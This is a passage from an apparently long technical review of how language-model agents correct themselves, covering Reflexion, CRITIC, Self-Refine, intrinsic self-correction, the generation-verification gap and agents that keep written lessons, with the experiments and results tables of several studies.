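The ALFWorld simulator reports when a task is complete but not when an attempt has become hopeless, so a hand-written rule ended an attempt if the agent repeated an action and got the same response more than three times, or if it took more than 30 actions. Reflexion solved 130 of 134 tasks over 12 rounds of learning. The comparison agent also restarted after failures, but without reflecting, and it stopped improving after six or seven trials. Extra attempts alone therefore do not explain the gap of 22 percentage points. Because the agents retried the same tasks, the result gives no evidence that a lesson from one room helps in another.

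On HotPotQA, the agent tried again when its answer did not match the answer key. When a question has only two options, learning that one is incorrect can reveal the right answer. In one of the paper's transcripts, the question is whether Jonny Craig or Pete Doherty has been a member of more bands. The agent answers Doherty, which is marked incorrect. On its second attempt, it counts seven bands for each musician but still concludes that Craig has been in more, which is the correct answer.

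Reflection did appear to help beyond the effect of the answer key. Shinn and colleagues compared the full method with a version that showed the agent its previous attempt but no written lesson. The full method was 8 points more accurate on 100 questions. Both versions retried a question only after the answer was marked wrong against the key, so this comparison is a better test of reflection than the total gain.

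In Reflexion's programming experiments, the agent used its self-written tests only to guide its retries. The final score came from the benchmark's hidden tests, which the agent never saw, so the rise on HumanEval from 80% to 91% did not depend on access to the answers. The improvement did come from several attempts, however, while the GPT-4 baseline had only one.

The tests were less reliable on MBPP. The agent submitted every program that passed its own tests, including the 16% or so that were wrong. Shinn and colleagues blame these false passes for the drop in accuracy from 80% to 77%, but their data suggest this is only part of the explanation. The false-pass rate was also 16% on a Rust version of MBPP, where Reflexion raised accuracy from 71% to 75%. Accuracy among accepted programs was therefore about 84% in both languages, which is well above the Rust baseline of 71% but only slightly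 above the Python baseline of 80%. In addition, 59% of the Python programs that failed the tests were correct, and each of these failures prompted the agent to revise a program unnecessarily.

### Removing the tests or the reflection

The most informative ablation used GPT-4 on the 50 hardest HumanEval problems, translated into the programming language Rust.

| Version | Runs self-written tests | Writes a reflection | Problems solved |
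|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, one attempt | No | No | 60% |
| Reflection without tests | No | Yes | 52% |
| Tests without reflection | Yes | No | 60% |
| Full Reflexion | Yes | Yes | 68% |

In this experiment, reflection without tests did harm because the agent could not tell whether its program worked. It had to revise in every round, and it damaged programs that had been correct. Without reflection, the agent received the test failures and compiler errors but did not turn them into working repairs, so test results produced a gain only when the model also explained them.

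A difference of eight points is only four problems out of 50, and the standard error of a single score near 60% is about seven points. Without the tests, the model also had no signal to stop revising, so the 52% score reflects forced revision as well as missing information. The ablation supports the view that Reflexion needs both components, but it is too small to measure how much each contributes.

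The model must also be capable enough to use the feedback. With StarChat-beta, a much weaker model, Reflexion left accuracy on HumanEval unchanged at 26%.

### WebShop and the problem of false lessons

Reflexion failed on WebShop, a simulated online store in which an agent must find and buy a product that matches a customer's request. Shinn and colleagues ran it on 100 requests and stopped after four trials because it showed no sign of improving. The reflections it wrote were also unhelpful. Shinn and colleagues attribute the failure to the variety of search queries the task demands. In ALFWorld the agent can read the permitted actions from its observations, whereas in WebShop it has to come up with a different and more precise query.

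Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026), in *Honest Lying*, offer another explanation after re-analysing logs that the Reflexion team had published. They classed a task's memory as having stopped changing if at least half of the reflections after the first were near-copies of earlier ones. They found this in 55 of the 67 WebShop tasks they examined, 16 of 50 in ALFWorld and 4 of 23 in HumanEval. Many of the repeated WebShop reflections recorded that the agent had clicked the wrong item, but not whether the size, colour or price was wrong. A bare failure signal doesn't contain that information, whereas a failed unit test identifies a particular input and output.

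The ALFWorld logs, from GPT-3.5, contain more striking errors. Across the 16 tasks with repetitive memories, none of the 121 reflections mentioned the object the agent was supposed to handle. In one task, the simulator began every trial by displaying the instruction to cool a mug and put it in a coffee machine, but all 14 reflections were about a tomato and a microwave.

To test whether the false lessons caused the failures, Dixit and colleagues reran the 16 tasks and erased the memory before each trial. The agent solved two tasks on the first trial, which had taken seven and eight trials in the original logs. It did not solve the other 14 in ten trials, although the paper lists several of these as taking six or fewer originally. Something besides memory probably differed between the two sets of runs, so the evidence that the false lessons did harm comes from two tasks.

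They then used a short program, instead of the model, to diagnose the failures. It extracted the actions that had led to "Nothing happens", along with any repeated actions, and inserted them into the reflection prompt. The share of reflections that named the right object rose to 86%, though the new prompt also restated the task. The agent solved three of the 16 tasks, one more than with no memory. The extra one was another mug-and-desk-lamp task, in which the agent had kept following a search plan from a different room. GPT-4o-mini, a later model, named the right object in every reflection without this help but solved only two tasks, so accurate lessons were not enough when the agent could not carry out the task.

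### CRITIC's verify-then-correct algorithm

CRITIC starts from an answer $y_0$ that the model has already written. Each round then has two steps:

1. **Verify.** The model writes a critique $c_i$ of its answer $y_i$. While doing so it can call a tool, and the tool's output becomes part of the critique.
2. **Correct.** If the critique finds the answer correct, the loop stops. Otherwise the model reads the question, the answer and the critique, and writes $y_{i+1}$.

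A few worked examples in the prompt showed the model how to proceed. For factual questions, Gou and colleagues gave it a Google search tool that returned up to 400 characters from the top page, and allowed three rounds of correction. For mathematics, the model wrote a Python program and an interpreter returned the result or an error message, for up to four rounds. The loop also stopped if the answer stayed the same for two rounds in a row.

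In one example, the model names Darryl Keen as the chief fire officer of Hertfordshire. Its first search finds nothing useful. A second shows that Keen retired in July 2021, and a third shows that Alex Woodman took over that September, so the model changes its answer to Woodman. The revision counted as wrong because the benchmark's answer was out of date. About half of the CRITIC errors the team sampled on HotPotQA came from ambiguous, incorrect or outdated labels.

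The no-tool version uses the same prompt, but the model must make up the search results or review its program without seeing the results of running it. The table gives the percentage of questions ChatGPT answered correctly. The last column comes from a separate oracle setting, in which the model tried to correct only the answers that were wrong according to the answer key.

| Task | First answer | CRITIC without the tool | CRITIC with the tool | CRITIC with the tool and oracle labels |
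|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigNQ (facts) | 51.8 | 55.2 | 62.0 | 69.6 |
| TriviaQA (facts) | 72.9 | 73.5 | 75.1 | 80.9 |
| HotPotQA (facts from several articles) | 32.7 | 33.1 | 40.3 | 44.3 |
| GSM8K (word problems) | 72.5 | 77.0 | 78.2 | 83.9 |
| SVAMP (word problems) | 82.0 | 82.0 | 83.3 | 89.0 |
| TabMWP (problems with tables) | 75.0 | 87.0 | 89.0 | 94.0 |

Search accounts for 6.8 of the 10.2 points gained on AmbigNQ, while the interpreter accounts for only 1.2 of the 5.7 gained on GSM8K. This difference makes sense because a search can return a fact the model hasn't learned, while an interpreter shows whether a program crashed or produced an absurd value, such as a negative number of pizzas. But 77% of the wrong GSM8K programs ran normally and contained a mistake in reasoning. CRITIC repaired 27% of these, compared with 57% of the programs with absurd outputs.

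The interpreter mattered more for an older model, text-davinci-003. The model's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 70.1% to 72.2% with the interpreter and fell to 68.3% without it. On SVAMP, however, its accuracy fell from 84.0% to 80.7% both with and without the interpreter.

Search helped ChatGPT much more when it checked a finished answer than when it composed the first one. When it searched while composing, through ReAct, it scored 52.0% on AmbigNQ, about the same as without search. Gou and colleagues also tested how well the model could judge its answers. On TriviaQA, its verdicts were right 83.8% of the time without search and 88.2% with it. Approving every answer would have been right 86.4% of the time.

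On GSM8K, CRITIC repaired 32.2% of the wrong answers and spoiled 4.3% of the right ones. Putting these rates into the formula from the first section reproduces the normal result:

$$0.725 \times (1 - 0.043) + 0.275 \times 0.322 \approx 0.782$$

If the answer key had only kept the model from changing right answers, accuracy would have been $0.725 + 0.275 \times 0.322 \approx 0.814$, or 81.4%. The actual oracle result was 83.9%, so the key probably also helped by keeping the model working on wrong answers it would otherwise have accepted.

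Gou and colleagues also compared critiques in the oracle setting with drawing fresh answers and using the answer key to pick the best. With ChatGPT, critiques scored higher on AmbigNQ (69.6% against 60.9%) and HotPotQA (44.3% against 42.0%) but slightly lower on TriviaQA. With the open model LLaMA-2-13B, fresh answers scored higher on TriviaQA and HotPotQA. Critiques can therefore help more than extra attempts alone, but this depended on the model and the task.

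A third experiment, on toxic language, produced the largest relative improvement. CRITIC had ChatGPT revise its text using scores from Perspective API, a Google service that rates text for toxicity. The chance that at least one of 25 continuations was toxic fell from 19.2% to 4.0%, but rose to 22.3% when ChatGPT revised without the scores. The model revised its text until its toxicity score was low enough, and the team used the same service to measure the final result, so the experiment does not show how people would have judged the text.

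### Agents that learn from written lessons today

The models in these experiments are now outdated, so the percentages don't show how much a current model would gain. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez, 2026) tested Reflexion with newer models on 250 tasks that required controlling several household devices. Five of the six models were less accurate with Reflexion than with a single direct answer, including GPT-5-mini (84.7% against 86.2%) and DeepSeek-R1 (76.6% against 79.0%). Most of that loss came from the ReAct loop, since adding reflection to ReAct changed the score by at most 1.1 points in either direction. On 25 tasks about recovering from failures, the differences were within the margin of error. The evaluator was a language model that looked for confused thoughts and repeated errors during a single attempt, so the agent received little outside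 information about whether it was succeeding.

More recent systems mostly keep lessons for use on new tasks. *Beyond Self-Reflection* (2026) traces this line from Reflexion through ExpeL, which extracts insights across training tasks, to ACE, which keeps adding to a written playbook. The robot agent in *Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons* (2026) can rewrite its entire memory, which is limited to 32 kilobytes, after each episode, so it can discard outdated advice.

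*How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system at IBM in detail. The agent worked in AppWorld, a simulation of nine everyday apps in which it writes code to complete a user's request. After each training task, the model wrote one to three lessons. AppWorld's checks, rather than the model's opinion, determined whether a lesson came from a success or a failure. The model then merged duplicates, which reduced 290 lessons to 191 for DeepSeek-V3.2. The agent then attempted 168 new tasks with all of its lessons in the context.

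| Model | Tasks completed without lessons | Tasks completed with all lessons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3% | 95.2% |
| GLM-5 | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79.8% | 89.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 63.4% | 64.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 39.9% | 51.2% |

Jayaram and colleagues treat differences of fewer than about five tasks, or three percentage points, as noise, which leaves clear gains for DeepSeek-V3.2 and gpt-oss-120b. Unlike the gains in the original Reflexion experiments, these were on tasks the agent had not seen. The weaker gpt-oss-120b did even better, at 55.4%, with about 29 selected lessons. DeepSeek-V3.2 benefited from having all the lessons, including 144 that came from a single episode. When the model condensed its lessons into 12 rules, its gain fell from 9.5 points to 2.9.

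One popular lesson wrongly told the agent to keep requesting pages of results until a page contained fewer items than the page limit. The agent assumed a limit of 20, but the default was 5, so it stopped after the first page and failed a task it had previously passed. The researchers had to correct the lesson by hand because the system counted how many episodes had produced a lesson but could not detect that it was false.

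*Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, calls self-reinforcing error the central risk of reflective memory and predicts that the risk will grow the longer an agent runs. *Always-On Agents* (2026) traces the risk to the step where an agent saves a lesson based on its own judgement, with no separate check that the lesson is true. Outside feedback on the attempt does not remove this risk. The model drew a false conclusion from AppWorld's verdicts even though they were accurate.

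Research on "skills", documents of instructions that an agent can load for a type of task, has produced conflicting results:

- In *SkillsBench* (2026), a model wrote skills in one session and a fresh agent used them in another. Success rates were 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than with no skills, while human-curated skills added 18.2 to 24.8 points.
- *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?* (2026) found no significant benefit across 56 tasks and nine model configurations. *FinSkillBench* (2026) found that self-written skills for investment tasks rarely improved accuracy.
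- In *SkillLearnBench* (2026), skills that a model revised using its own feedback raised accuracy from 10% to 31% in one set of results, still far below human-written skills.
- *MUSE-Autoskill* (2026) reports an increase from 74.9% to 85.2% on the tasks its self-created skills covered, above the 81.2% it reached with human skills.

A plausible explanation is that instructions written in advance contain little the model didn't already know, while instructions revised after use can record what happened. The evidence only partly fits this explanation. In *SkillLearnBench*, feedback from a teacher model helped less than self-feedback, partly because agents often ignored the resulting skills. *SkillAxe* (Gautam, Radhakrishna and Gulwani, 2026) improved model-written skills without answer labels, test suites or rewards from the environment, and closed 47% to 67% of the gap between them and human-written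 skills.

### Training the lessons into the weights

Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026) train an agent on written lessons in *Agent-Reflex*, so that it no longer has to read them. They built 557 simulated tool environments and made the tools fail in ways copied from real error messages. Nine models attempted the tasks. Another model compared successful and failed attempts at the same task and extracted 1,170 rules for recovering from errors.

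Training then had two stages. In the first, the program rewound a failed attempt to the point just before its first mistake, put the relevant rule in the context and let the model continue. If a verifier accepted the outcome, the program deleted the rule and fine-tuned the model on the rest, which trained it to recover as it would with the rule in context. In other examples, the task restarted from the beginning or a simulated user corrected the agent. The second stage was reinforcement learning against a verifier, with an extra signal for each token based on how much more probable the token became when the same model had the rule in context.

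All the methods in the comparison used Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The overall score is an average over five tool-use benchmarks, of which VitaBench has the longest tasks.

| Method | Where the lessons are | Overall | VitaBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B alone | None | 40.2 | 11.4 |
| Reflexion | Context | 44.7 | 6.8 |
| ExpeL | Context | 37.9 | 7.3 |
| Agent-Reflex | Weights | 58.6 | 17.5 |

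Reflexion still helped on average, but it made the model worse on VitaBench. Dong and colleagues point out that the model that failed also writes the critique. If a tool returns something plausible but wrong, nothing in the context contradicts the failed plan, and the critique tends to repeat that plan.

The gap of about 14 points between Agent-Reflex and Reflexion overstates the benefit of moving lessons into the weights, because Agent-Reflex also had extensive practice with tools. EnvScaler is a closer comparison, since it trained the same base model on the tasks that Agent-Reflex used for reinforcement learning, but without the recovery rules. It scored 50.9, which is 7.7 points below Agent-Reflex, and some of that difference may come from the additional environments used for fine-tuning. An ablation gives more direct evidence that the recovery examples mattered. Leaving out the rewound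 attempts lowered the score from 45.9 to 41.3 on a benchmark with deliberately unreliable tools and users.

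## Reflection with no outside feedback: when it helps and when it harms

Intrinsic self-correction is reflection without outside feedback, such as Reflexion without its tests or CRITIC without its search engine. In small ablations in those two papers, it sometimes helped a little and sometimes made results worse. Larger experiments show that its effect depends mostly on how accurate the first answers are and how well the model can check answers of that kind.

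### Self-Refine and the three-prompt protocol

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, gave the method its best-known form. One model carries out three steps:

1. **Generate.** The model writes a first output.
2. **Feedback.** The model reads the task and its output and writes comments. Examples in the prompt steer it towards comments that identify a particular fault and a particular remedy, such as replacing a slow loop with the formula $n(n+1)/2$.
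3. **Refine.** The model reads the task, its earlier outputs and its earlier comments, and writes a new version.

The last two steps repeat until the feedback contains a signal to stop, up to four rounds. Huang and colleagues tested the same loop (answer, review, answer again) with plainer instructions and at most two rounds.

The results for GPT-4 varied widely by task.

| Task | Measure | First output | After Self-Refine |
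|---|---|---|---|
| Replying in a dialogue | Share of comparisons won | 25.4% | 74.6% |
| Reversing the sentiment of a text | Share of comparisons won | 3.8% | 36.2% |
| Writing a text that uses 20 to 30 given concepts | Concepts covered | 15.0% | 45.0% |
| Making programs faster | Programs improved | 27.3% | 36.0% |
| Mathematical word problems | Problems solved | 92.9% | 93.1% |

The dialogue figures add up to 100% because judges compared the first reply directly with the revised one. They usually preferred the revision, but a 49-point gap in preference is not comparable to a 49-point gain in accuracy. Madaan and colleagues also had people compare ChatGPT's refined outputs with four unrefined samples, and they still preferred the refined ones. Extra attempts alone therefore don't explain the gains on these tasks, although a full run of the loop takes more than four calls to the model.

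The loop barely improved results in mathematics. ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" for 94% of the problems, although about a quarter of its answers were wrong, so it must have approved at least three-quarters of its wrong answers. The gain rose to more than five points when an outside source indicated which answers were wrong, so the model could fix some mistakes it had failed to notice. The team also read 35 failed refinements of programs and mathematical solutions. Faulty feedback accounted for 94% of the failures, and in the other 6% the model carried out good feedback badly.

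### The condition for a gain

The first section gave a formula for accuracy after one round of review without oracle labels. With $a$ for the first accuracy, $f$ for the share of wrong answers fixed and $s$ for the share of right answers spoiled, it is

$$a' = a + (1-a)f - as$$

which is higher than $a$ only if

$$s < f\,\frac{1-a}{a}$$

The table shows the limit on $s$ for a model that fixes 30% of its wrong answers.

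| First accuracy $a$ | Revision helps only if it spoils fewer than |
|---|---|
| 50% | 30% of right answers |
| 70% | 12.9% |
| 90% | 3.3% |
| 97% | 0.9% |

If a model answers 90% of questions correctly, there are nine correct answers that revision could spoil for every wrong answer it could fix. The same tendency to revise can therefore raise scores on a hard test and lower them on an easy one.

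Developers can't simply adjust the two rates separately. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) splits self-correction into the ability to keep right answers and the ability to fix wrong ones, and reports a trade-off between them when prompts or worked examples change a model's behaviour. Telling a model to be more critical tends to raise both $f$ and $s$.

A simple model of revision shows what the review has to contribute. Suppose the model answers a certain question correctly with probability $p$. On review, it flags a wrong answer with probability $h$ and a right one with probability $q$, and it replaces every flagged answer with a fresh attempt, which is again right with probability $p$. Then $f = hp$ and $s = q(1-p)$, and the change in accuracy is

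$$(1-p)hp - pq(1-p) = p(1-p)(h-q)$$

Revision helps whenever the model flags wrong answers more often than right ones, even if the second attempt is no more accurate than the first. If the model flags 60% of wrong answers ($h = 0.6$) and 20% of right ones ($q = 0.2$), revision raises accuracy by 10 points when first-attempt accuracy is $p = 0.5$ and by 3.6 points when $p = 0.9$. In practice, the model makes its second attempt after reading its first answer and a list of alleged faults. If those faults are imaginary, it may do worse than if it had started over.

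### The negative results of 2023

Huang and colleagues ran their protocol on the GSM8K word problems, first with oracle labels and then without them.

| Accuracy on GSM8K | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4-Turbo | Llama-2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 75.9% | 95.5% | 91.5% | 62.0% |
| With oracle labels | 84.3% | 97.5% | not tested | not tested |
| No labels, one round | 75.1% | 91.5% | 88.0% | 43.5% |
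| No labels, two rounds | 74.7% | 89.0% | 90.0% | 36.5% |

GPT-4 at first answered 191 of 200 questions correctly. With the labels, it repaired four of its nine wrong answers. Without them, it finished with 178 right answers, so it must have spoiled at least 13. Under the condition above, spoiling just ten would have left it worse off even if it had repaired all nine wrong answers.

These models are now old, and the results are best read as history. They showed that earlier gains had depended on the labels, and that the problem was the model's judgement of its own answers. They are weaker evidence about what a careful prompt could achieve, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were told to "find problems with your answer", which implies that there are some.

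Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*. They compared that instruction with two others. One asked whether the answer was correct or incorrect, and the other, a neutral instruction, avoided both words and asked the model to verify whether it had given the most appropriate answer. They set the temperature to zero because GPT-3.5's self-correction got worse as the temperature rose. The table gives accuracy on CommonSenseQA, the multiple-choice test on which GPT-3.5 did so badly in the earlier study.

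| Model | First answer | "Find problems" | "Correct or incorrect" | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.9% | 66.3% | 72.6% | 76.0% |
| GPT-4 | 84.1% | 73.6% | 82.8% | 84.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.2% | 62.7% | 73.3% | 75.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 66.0% | 66.8% | 66.7% | 66.7% |

For three of the four models, most of the harm came from the prompt's wording. The neutral prompt removed the harm but had little benefit. Averaged over all the test sets, it added between 0.6 and 1.1 points, which Liu and colleagues report as statistically significant, but this gain is small given that the method needs two extra calls per question.

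Their explanation is that a review works like additional chain of thought. GPT-3.5 scored 75.4% on CommonSenseQA when it answered without reasoning. Reviewing that answer raised its accuracy to 75.9% when it reasoned before giving a verdict, but lowered it to 74.8% when it gave the verdict first. It also scored 75.9% without a review when it reasoned before answering. Each of these changes is only about seven questions out of 1,221, so they fit the explanation but are too small to establish it.

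### Extra attempts and better first prompts

Self-correction takes at least two calls to the model, and usually three or more, so a single first answer is a weak baseline. Huang and colleagues made a fairer comparison between a debate method and self-consistency, or majority voting, using the same number of responses for each. In the debate method, three copies of GPT-3.5 answer a question, read one another's answers and answer again.

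| Responses per question | Debate | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | not applicable | 82.5% |
| 6 | 83.2% | 85.3% |
| 9 | 83.0% | 88.2% |

A single answer scored 76.7% in this experiment. Debate improved accuracy, but taking the same number of independent answers improved it more. The copies in a debate read one another's answers, so their second attempts are no longer independent, and an error that one copy accepts can spread to the others. Solitary review compares even less favourably, because with a slightly later version of GPT-3.5, using three calls to answer, review and revise lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, while using three calls for voting raised it by 5.8.

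Voting works only when a program can match and count the answers, so it doesn't help with dialogue replies or essays, the tasks on which Self-Refine did best.

Those gains have a different weakness, because some of the first prompts left out part of the task. In Self-Refine's test of using 20 to 30 concepts in one text, the first prompt did not clearly require all of them, while the feedback prompt instructed the model to find the missing ones. When Huang and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-3.5 and the original prompts, revision raised coverage from 53.0% to 61.1%. When they added a sentence to the first prompt requiring all the concepts, coverage rose to 81.8% in a single call, and revising those texts lowered it to 75.1%.

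In their 2024 survey, Kamoi and colleagues turned this objection into a general rule that a fair test of self-correction must start from the best first answer the model can produce with the information available. They concluded that, by this standard, no major study up to May 2024 had shown prompted self-correction working in general tasks. They noted that Self-Refine had also used faulty worked examples, including some with wrong labels, in some first prompts but not in the corresponding revision prompts. Under the survey's checklist, researchers who report that self-correction fails should also have tried strong review prompts, and "find problems with your answer" is arguably not strong enough.

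The survey made an exception for tasks in which checking is much easier than answering. One example is a request for a list, such as politicians born in New York, where the model can check each name with a separate question. Another is the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers to make 24. Finding a combination that works can take many attempts, but checking one takes a line of arithmetic.

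### Evidence from newer models

Stav and colleagues built their 2026 study around this idea that the task matters. They tested five newer models at temperature zero on tasks that included the Boolean satisfiability problem (SAT), where a model must set each variable in a logical formula to true or false so that every clause in the formula holds. They also used BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH), a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which contains expert-level academic questions. In Codenames, the model gives a one-word clue that should lead a partner to three target words and away from three decoys. The partner gains a point for each target and loses one for each decoy.

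| Model | SAT | BBEH, open answers | BBEH, multiple choice | HLE, multiple choice | Codenames score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6 → 65.0 | 17.0 → 25.7 | 27.8 → 26.5 | 9.5 → 12.5 | 1.18 → 1.22 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6 → 93.6 | 28.8 → 31.9 | 35.0 → 34.5 | 11.0 → 13.5 | 0.99 → 0.89 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6 → 92.7 | 35.3 → 47.0 | 39.0 → 42.8 | 13.5 → 20.0 | 0.95 → 1.03 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7 → 82.9 | 38.2 → 43.4 | 42.0 → 47.8 | 16.5 → 23.5 | 1.20 → 1.29 |
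| Gemini Pro | 97.0 → 100 | 80.9 → 82.3 | 84.0 → 85.1 | 34.2 → 35.4 | 1.89 → 2.07 |

All five models improved on SAT, and the gains were large wherever the first answers left much room for improvement. The changes on BBEH and HLE were smaller but mostly positive, though two models did slightly worse on BBEH's multiple-choice questions. Stav and colleagues also report how many answers changed from wrong to right and from right to wrong. Dividing these counts by the numbers of wrong and right first answers, respectively, gives $f$ and $s$.

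| Model | SAT: wrong answers fixed | SAT: right answers spoiled | HLE: wrong answers fixed | HLE: right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 50% | 6% | 10% | 63% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74% | 0% | 12% | 77% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 68% | 0.5% | 17% | 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 58% | 0.7% | 19% | 52% |
| Gemini Pro | 100% | 0% | 16% | 27% |

On SAT, the models corrected at least half of their wrong answers and kept nearly all the right ones, as successful self-correction should. The gains on HLE have a different cause. Haiku 4.5 started with 22 right answers out of 200, then changed 17 of them to wrong answers and corrected 22 of its wrong ones. Its accuracy rose because it had eight times as many wrong answers as right ones at first, so correcting a small share of them outweighed the losses. Correcting answers at this rate doesn't require much insight. On questions with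 six options, choosing at random among the five untried ones would correct 20% of wrong answers, more than any of these models did.

Haiku 4.5 did worse in Codenames after revising its clues. It changed 98.7% of them, so its review hardly distinguished good clues from bad ones. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite changed 85% of its clues and improved, so frequent revision is not always harmful.

To test whether ease of checking explains the gains, two language models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, rated the 23 BBEH sub-tasks for verifiability, meaning how easily someone could check a proposed answer. These ratings had a rank correlation of 0.65 with the average gain from self-correction, on a scale from −1 to 1. Ratings of how much reasoning a task needs correlated at 0.54. Movie recommendation, which scored low on both, lost 4.3 points. One exception was zebra puzzles (logic puzzles about who owns what),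 which had the largest gain, 16.2 points, although the judges rated them below average for verifiability. The correlation ranged from 0.13 to 0.68 across individual models. The pattern seems real, but 23 tasks and two model judges are not enough to establish how strong it is.

The study's main omission is a comparison at equal compute. It did not test majority voting, repeated sampling or longer reasoning in the first answer, so the three-call protocol used for BBEH and HLE was compared with a single call. The same set-up made debate look useful in 2023. On SAT, majority voting might do badly because a formula can have several solutions, which would split the votes. A fairer baseline there would be to sample several assignments and have the model check each one.

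Some of the BBEH gain may also come from the ordinary benefit of chain of thought. The first prompt describes the model as a "precise short-answer engine", while the revision prompt allows it to think step by step. Stav and colleagues checked that their revision prompts added no task information or hidden labels, but permission to write out the working can itself raise accuracy. The HLE comparison is cleaner because the first prompt there already includes an instruction to reason step by step.

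### The argument that nothing new arrives

Huang and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect reflection to fail. They ask why a model that can correct its answer didn't give the right one in the first place.

1. When a model revises, it has the question, the prompts, its weights and its first answer.
2. It produced the first answer from the question and the weights, along with some random choices, so that answer contains no further information about what is right.
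3. An instruction to review the answer contains none either.
4. A revised answer can be more accurate on average only if it uses information that was not available for the first.
5. Therefore revision without outside feedback cannot raise average accuracy.

The claims about what information the model has are correct. Let $x$ be the question, $\theta$ the model's weights, $y$ its first answer and $z$ the right answer. Then $I(z; y \mid x, \theta) = 0$, where $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Reading $y$ therefore doesn't help someone who already has $x$ and $\theta$ and unlimited time to work out their consequences.

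A model can become more accurate without new information, because its time is limited and its first answer uses only part of what the question and the weights imply. In the debate experiment, voting over nine answers raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 76.7% to 88.2%, even though all nine came from the same question and the same weights. If better accuracy required new information, self-consistency and chain of thought could not work either.

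Huang and colleagues claim, more cautiously, that a well-aligned model with a good first prompt should already give the best response for that prompt and sampling method. This may be roughly true of a model that has already reasoned at length, and it fits Gemini Pro's small gains on BBEH and HLE. But this claim about model performance has to be tested by experiment; it does not follow from the absence of new information.

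SAT shows how computation can substitute for new information. One formula from the study has 19 variables and 40 clauses. The formula determines which assignments are solutions, so a reader has all the relevant information from the start. There are $2^{19}$, or 524,288, possible assignments. Good methods don't have to try them all, but finding a solution can still take a long search. Checking a proposed assignment takes one pass through the 40 clauses. A failed clause gives the model information that its first answer did not use and shows which variables to reconsider.

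Recall of an isolated fact is different. If a model's weights hold no trace of who won a certain match, the model can't work out the name from the question, however long it reasons. Reviewing its answer only draws on the same weights again. The argument from information is correct in this case because the model lacks information, not time to compute.

### The generation-verification gap

The difference between how well a model can check an answer and how well it can produce one is the generation-verification gap. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, made it measurable by asking how much a model's own checks improve a pile of its own answers. They sampled 128 answers to each question and had the same model score each answer once. They then discarded those that scored below a threshold and compared the accuracy of the rest with that of the whole pile:

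$$\text{gap} = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\Pr(\text{right} \mid \text{accepted}, x) - \Pr(\text{right} \mid x)\Big]$$

$\mathbb{E}_x$ is the average over questions. Suppose 32 of the 128 answers to a question are right, and the model accepts 24 of those and 24 of the 96 wrong ones. Half of the accepted answers are right, compared with a quarter of all answers, so the gap for this question is 25 percentage points. The gap is positive when the model accepts right answers more often than wrong ones, which is the condition $h > q$ from the simple model of revision. A relative version divides each question's gap by the share of its answers that are wrong. In this example, that share is 75%, so the relative gap is one-third.

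This measures selection rather than repair, since the model never rewrites anything. It therefore isolates judgement better than the three-prompt protocol, in which a good check can still lead to a bad revision. The experiments used base models to keep the effects of later training out of the results.

Filtering barely helped the Qwen-2 models on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. The 72-billion-weight model answered 41.5% correctly, and filtering added 0.3 points. The gain stayed below one point for the models from 1.5 to 72 billion weights. On 4-by-4 Sudoku puzzles, however, filtering raised the largest model's accuracy from 8.8% to 25.8%, while the smaller models gained essentially nothing.

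The smaller models failed even though Sudoku is a standard example of a problem that is easier to check than to solve. Song and colleagues suggest that checking still takes some reasoning, and that the models' training text probably contained many checked mathematical solutions but few checked Sudoku grids. For reflection to help, then, checking has to be easier than solving for the particular model, not just in theory.

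Experiments on graph colouring had already pointed to this problem. The task is to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points share a colour, and a short program can check a colouring in one pass through the connections. Stechly, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023), in *GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong*, found that GPT-4 was bad at producing colourings and no better at checking them. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2024) describes a typical error, in which GPT-4 picked two unconnected points of the same colour, claimed they were connected, and rejected the colouring for that reason. The newer models' results on SAT, a similar problem, suggest that such checking has improved considerably since.

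Reflection on facts is less hopeless than the near-zero gap on Natural Questions suggests. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, taught eight open models invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, by training them on short paraphrased sentences. In every case the model could recognise a correct statement of the fact before it could produce the fact when asked. When the models were then trained on unrelated material, they also lost the ability to produce the facts faster than the ability to recognise them. A model can therefore recognise a fact that it has learned too weakly to recall.

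Current models show the same pattern. GPT-5.4 was right about half the time when asked for the final scores of basketball games from around 2013. When given proposed scores, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the incorrect ones. But someone else had supplied the proposals, including the correct score. A model that reviews its own answer has to produce the correct answer itself, and the wrong answers it reviews are its own mistakes, which may be harder for it to reject. This probably explains much of the difference from Natural Questions, where the models judged only their own answers.

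Davidson and colleagues found that more reasoning did not change how often GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 answered correctly about such facts or how well they checked answers overall, though it made the OpenAI models more likely to accept both correct and incorrect statements. Outdated facts are even harder. After the team retrained the open models on a changed fact, the models gave the new answer when asked but accepted both the new and old answers as correct, so they would approve an outdated statement when reviewing it.

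## Training a model on its own confidence or majority vote

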